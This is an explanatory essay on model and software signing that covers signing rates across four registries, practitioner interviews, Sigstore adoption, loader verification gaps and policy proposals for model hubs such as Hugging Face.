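Hashing and signing add little to download time for most people, yet few publishers sign their models and few users check the files they receive. Most of the evidence about why comes from ordinary software, where signing has a longer history and researchers can compare sites with different rules. It suggests that people sign when their publishing site requires it or a tool does it for them, and that news of attacks makes little difference.

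### Signing rates on four registries

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared PyPI, Maven Central, Docker Hub and Hugging Face. Maven Central is the main registry for Java packages, and Docker Hub holds container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The study selected projects with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023, counted their signatures and tried to verify them. For Hugging Face, it counted commits instead of versions because models there have no consistent version numbers.

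| Registry | Rule on signing | Signed, 2023 | Signed, 2015–2023 | Share of signatures valid, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 94.1% | 68.5% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional, played down from 2018, removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Optional | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.2% |

These figures come from the paper's second version, and the first version's differ.

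In 2023, publishers made about 2.02 million commits to the Hugging Face models in the sample. They signed about 1,240 of them, and the website marked only 296 of those as verified. Meiklejohn and colleagues could not find out why the others were not verified, because Hugging Face does not publish the keys and its engineers declined to share them. A model can have one signed commit among many unsigned ones, so the share of models with any signature is higher than the share of signed commits. It is above 0.1%, but Meiklejohn and colleagues put it below 2%.

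On Maven Central and PyPI, missing, expired, revoked or faulty public keys caused more than 99% of signature failures in 2023. The researchers counted an expired key as a failure even if it was valid when the publisher signed. On Maven Central, 23.0% of signatures failed because of expired keys, but publishers had made only about a sixth of those after the key expired. Counting the rest as valid would raise Maven Central's share of valid signatures to about 88%, and the same adjustment would raise PyPI's to about 64%. All signatures on Docker Hub were valid because its signing tool does not let anyone upload a bad one.

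### Policies, attacks and standards

Schorlemmer and colleagues studied why signing rates differ between registries with a quasi-experiment, in which they compared groups that already differed and looked at what happened when conditions changed. Ideally, a researcher would assign publishers to registries at random, but this is impractical. If signing changed at one registry within six months of a new policy there but stayed the same elsewhere, they took this as evidence that the policy had an effect. A rise at several registries after a famous attack would suggest that publishers were responding to the attack.

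The researchers assume that the registries are alike in every other way that affects signing. They cite earlier studies that found similar habits across software registries, but acknowledge that Hugging Face may be different because many of its publishers are researchers, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices. They left Hugging Face out of the before-and-after tests because it had too few signatures. Their conclusion about policy is therefore based on ordinary software, and extending it to models is a plausible guess.

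In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and signing there fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub began showing more information about each image, and signing rose there but not at PyPI or Maven Central.

Attacks did not noticeably increase signing. An intrusion at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing did not rise noticeably until about nine months later, after the change to the website. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders put malicious code into a company's software updates and reached many of its customers. Neither the attack nor the US government order and guidance that followed had a discernible effect at any of the registries.

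These before-and-after results are not very strong evidence by themselves. Docker Hub's change did not require anyone to sign, so it may not have caused the rise. The tests also showed a small change on Docker Hub after PyPI's decision in 2018, which was probably a coincidence. Maven Central began requiring signatures ten years before the data start, so the study could not compare signing rates there before and after the requirement.

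The contrast between PyPI and Maven Central is more convincing. Both used PGP signatures, but publishers signed 1.2% of files on PyPI and 94.1% on Maven Central. A gap that large is hard to explain without Maven Central's requirement that publishers sign.

A six-month window could also miss slower effects. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the SolarWinds attack led to the creation of Sigstore. An attack may therefore lead to better tools, and eventually to new rules, even if it doesn't persuade individual publishers to start signing.

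Publishers who have signed once are much more likely to sign again. On Hugging Face, the chance that a commit has a signature is 0.07% overall but 15.1% if an earlier commit to the same model had one. On Docker Hub, the chance rises from 2.47% to 88.3%. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the effort of getting started puts people off. That is probably part of the reason, but the same pattern would appear even if getting started were easy, because publishers who care about security would sign every release.

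### How PyPI dropped PGP signatures

PyPI ended support for PGP signatures on May 23, 2023, two days after William Woodruff, a security engineer, published a review of them. He found that few projects signed and that many of the signatures could not be verified, often because the public key was missing. Schorlemmer and colleagues found similar problems in their data for 2023, when the public key was missing for 23.4% of PyPI's signatures and the owner had revoked it for another 18.5%.

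A signature that nobody can verify doesn't protect users and may make a package look safer than it is. PyPI lost little security by removing support for signatures, because so few of them were valid.

PyPI's later attestations, which the official GitHub workflow adds by default, are much more common than PGP signatures were. In 2025, 17% of uploads carried an attestation, about 14 times the 1.2% rate for PGP, although the two figures cover different periods. Because PyPI did not require attestations, this suggests that a good default can raise signing rates without a rule. But the new system also removed the need to manage keys, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the default.

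### What people who sign do with other people's signatures

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 security practitioners from 13 organizations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*. The interviews typically lasted about 50 minutes. They first recruited members of a conference's organizing committee and found the others through contacts and recommendations.

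All 18 participants reported that their teams sign their finished products, but far fewer check signatures on what they receive. Three verified signatures on their colleagues' code, and nobody verified those from outside contributors. Three verified signatures on packages from elsewhere, but treated this as optional. One participant, whose team signs its code changes without verifying the signatures, said that if somebody stopped signing, "I don't think much would really happen." Another, whose company signs its container images, knew of no customer who verified the signatures.

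These people were probably more interested in signing than most. Many of them worked on security products, and one of the researchers contributes to a signing tool. If they rarely check signatures, ordinary developers probably check them even less often. The sample is small and covers software in general, so it is weak evidence of how common these habits are among people who use models.

When Kalu and colleagues asked participants about difficulties with signing, ten mentioned managing keys, more than any other problem. Six said that nobody verifies the signatures, and five said that setting up signing takes expertise their engineers often lack. Ten participants considered a signature a strong guarantee of where software came from, while four said their organizations signed mainly to meet a requirement.

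### Are keys the main obstacle?

Sigstore was meant to solve the problem of managing keys by replacing long-lived keys with a login. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues) studied how well this works, using 17 interviews that appear to come from the same set. Thirteen participants said their organizations used Sigstore, and six of those organizations had previously used no signing tool. Eight participants praised how easy it was to use, but six had trouble with the transparency log, because it is public or because they needed to work offline. Six reported problems with speed or with limits on how many signatures the public servers accept, and six complained about the documentation.

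Hardly anyone in these interviews mentioned monitoring the log, without which a thief's signatures go unnoticed.

The difficulty of managing keys explains why so many signatures are invalid, but not why so few publishers sign. Docker Hub's tool managed the keys for publishers, yet they signed only 1.0% of images in 2023. Maven Central's publishers had to manage PGP keys themselves, but they signed 97.1% of their files because the repository required signatures. A model hub that adopted Sigstore without changing its rules or defaults might therefore have fewer invalid signatures without getting many more publishers to sign.

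### Defaults and responsibility

For users, defaults probably matter most. Debian's apt and Go's download command check files automatically, so nearly everyone who uses them is protected. Most machine learning loaders check nothing or only a digest unless the user asks for more, and few people look for an option they have never needed.

A library could easily turn on digest checks for downloads from Hugging Face, because the hub already supplies a digest for every large file. Signature checks are harder. A loader that rejected unsigned models would reject nearly everything on the hub, but if it accepted them, an attacker could get around the check by deleting the signature. The loader would also need a record of whose signature each model should carry. Because almost nothing is signed, users have little reason to check, which in turn gives publishers little reason to sign. A loader could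 begin as apt does with repositories, by recording which publishers have signed before and refusing unsigned releases from them.

It is also unclear who is responsible for checking. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined five machine learning frameworks and five hubs and concluded that most address security only partly, often by leaving it to the user.

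The researchers encountered the problem themselves when they found that Keras's "safe mode", which is supposed to block harmful code in model files, did nothing for an older file format and gave no warning. Google's security team did not consider safe mode reliable enough to count as a security barrier, so it declined to treat this as a flaw it should fix and referred the researchers to the Keras developers, who then fixed it. The case concerned harmful code and not signatures, but users could not have known beforehand which team, if any, was responsible for the protection.

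Companies that run models on their own servers have a similar gap. Many Kubernetes clusters can refuse to start a container image that lacks an approved signature. But Kliukovkin points out that KServe usually downloads the weights after that decision, so the signature check doesn't cover them. An administrator could reasonably but wrongly believe the cluster checks everything it runs.

### Trust in the hub

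Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, recruited through social media and direct contact, and analyzed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Thirty-nine of them (74%) said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads.

Reassuring names also made respondents much more comfortable. When an example program turned off Keras's safe mode, they rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 44 of them worried about harmful code. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight still worried. But the researchers had found several ways around safe mode. They also made two harmful files in another format, Skops, which Hugging Face labeled "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format.

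People who trust the hub this much may see no need to check a download themselves. The survey doesn't establish this, because its questions covered scanners and loading options, not digests or signatures. Some of this trust is reasonable, since scanning catches harmful uploads that a signature would not.

### Research habits, frequent changes and rare attacks

Schorlemmer and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face's low signing rate may reflect the habits of researchers, who often publish a model to accompany a paper and then move on. Nobody seems to have tested this. It may well be true, but signing was also rare in 2023 on PyPI and Docker Hub, where far more of the publishers are software developers, so researchers' habits aren't needed to explain the low rate. The survey respondents don't seem indifferent to security either, since many worried about harmful code when safe mode was off.

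Frequent changes alone probably don't explain why few publishers sign their models. Spoczynski and Melara argue that fine-tuning and other updates keep changing models, so publishers have to measure and sign them repeatedly. But ordinary software changes at least as often. In Schorlemmer and colleagues' sample, the average Maven Central package had about 41 versions over the nine years, while the average Hugging Face model had about 21 commits, yet Maven Central's publishers signed nearly all of their releases. Once a build system signs automatically, another release takes almost no extra work. Frequent changes are a bigger problem when different people make them, because the original publisher's signature does not cover an adapted copy.

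Checking may also seem unnecessary because there is no confirmed case of someone replacing an honest publisher's weights on a hub. Evidence from ordinary software gives little reason to expect that a serious case would change many minds. Four of the 18 practitioners in the first interview study had experienced an attack on their software supply chain. All four organizations fixed the immediate problem and two changed their wider security process, but none changed how it signed software.

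### The case for waiting

Meiklejohn and colleagues want hubs to adopt signing. The most reasonable opposing view, they write, is that tampering is not the most urgent problem with open models, that the tools are still too unstable to deploy, and that any workable solution would cost too much.

They reply that signing adds about half a second to the time needed to hash a model, which answers the objection about computing time but not the one about staff time. One participant in the first interview study, whose company signs hundreds of container images a day, described building its signing system as "a pretty significant engineering effort". A small research group that releases two models a year would not need such a system, but somebody would still have to learn the tool and tell users which identity to expect.

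Meiklejohn and colleagues answer the objection that the tools are unstable by proposing that hubs adopt signing before frameworks do. Publishers already have to log in to upload a model, so the hub could act as the identity provider and the upload tool could sign every model by default, with no keys and no second login. The hub could verify each signature on arrival and show the result, and users could verify it again. If the format changed, the hub would have to update its software, but the thousands of programs that load models would not need to change.

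This plan would probably raise signing rates more than any improvement to the signing tool, because it changes the default. However, an intruder who controlled the hub's login system could obtain certificates in any publisher's name. The forged signatures would appear in the public log, but publishers would notice them only if they were watching it. Publishers who signed with an outside account, such as one from Google or their own company, would keep the stronger protection.

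The objection that signing isn't urgent is harder to answer, because signing would have stopped few of the known attacks. The reason to act now is the risk of a break-in at a hub or a major publisher.

### Who signs and who verifies

Among large developers of open-weight models, NVIDIA signs everything it publishes in its NGC catalog, as Liu and Tsai note, and IBM signs its Granite models. In 2025, Kaggle's staff were working with Meiklejohn and colleagues to add signing to its hub.

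Verification lags behind signing. PyTorch, Keras, Ollama and Hugging Face's Python client all load models without checking a publisher's signature. According to Kliukovkin, checking a model at download is still manual, even for NVIDIA's signed models. Red Hat sells a Kubernetes tool that verifies a model before the program using it starts, but only if an administrator has marked that program for checking.

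In October 2023, Google said it aimed to build signing into the functions that frameworks use to save models, and verification into the functions that load them. Models would then have been checked automatically, as packages are for apt's users. More than three years later, the main frameworks still don't do this. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more modest plan in which hubs act before frameworks, so that the first step depends on a few companies instead of many separate software projects.

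Some companies may get automatic checks through Kubernetes, which since version 1.36 has had stable support for attaching a container image to a program as a read-only folder. The image can hold a model, so a cluster can apply the signature rules it already has for other images. Kliukovkin has added this option to KServe, but notes that the usual checking tools still need custom settings to recognize such images. Most publishers release their models as ordinary files, so somebody must also repackage each one as an image.

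### Government guidance and NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

Governments have begun to ask for these checks. In its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, the UK government asks developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that others can verify them. In guidance on AI data security issued in May 2025, the US National Security Agency and several partner agencies recommended hashes for detecting changes to stored or transmitted data, and digital signatures for datasets used in training.

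Both documents are voluntary, and similar advice has had little effect on software signing. In the first interview study, nine participants said that standards and regulations had influenced their organizations' security practices, such as keeping lists of software components, but only two of the nine connected this influence with signing. Guidance may have more effect if government buyers or model hubs make it a requirement.

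In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, the hub with the most influence. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Until then, NVIDIA cannot set the hub's signing policy.

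If the sale goes through, a company that already signs its own models will decide what Hugging Face asks of other publishers. Hugging Face could require signatures and stay open, because anyone with an account could sign. Maven Central requires them, and Schorlemmer and colleagues see no sign that this made it less popular. They predict that a registry that both required signatures and provided its own signing tool would have a high signing rate and few invalid signatures, though none of the four they studied did both.
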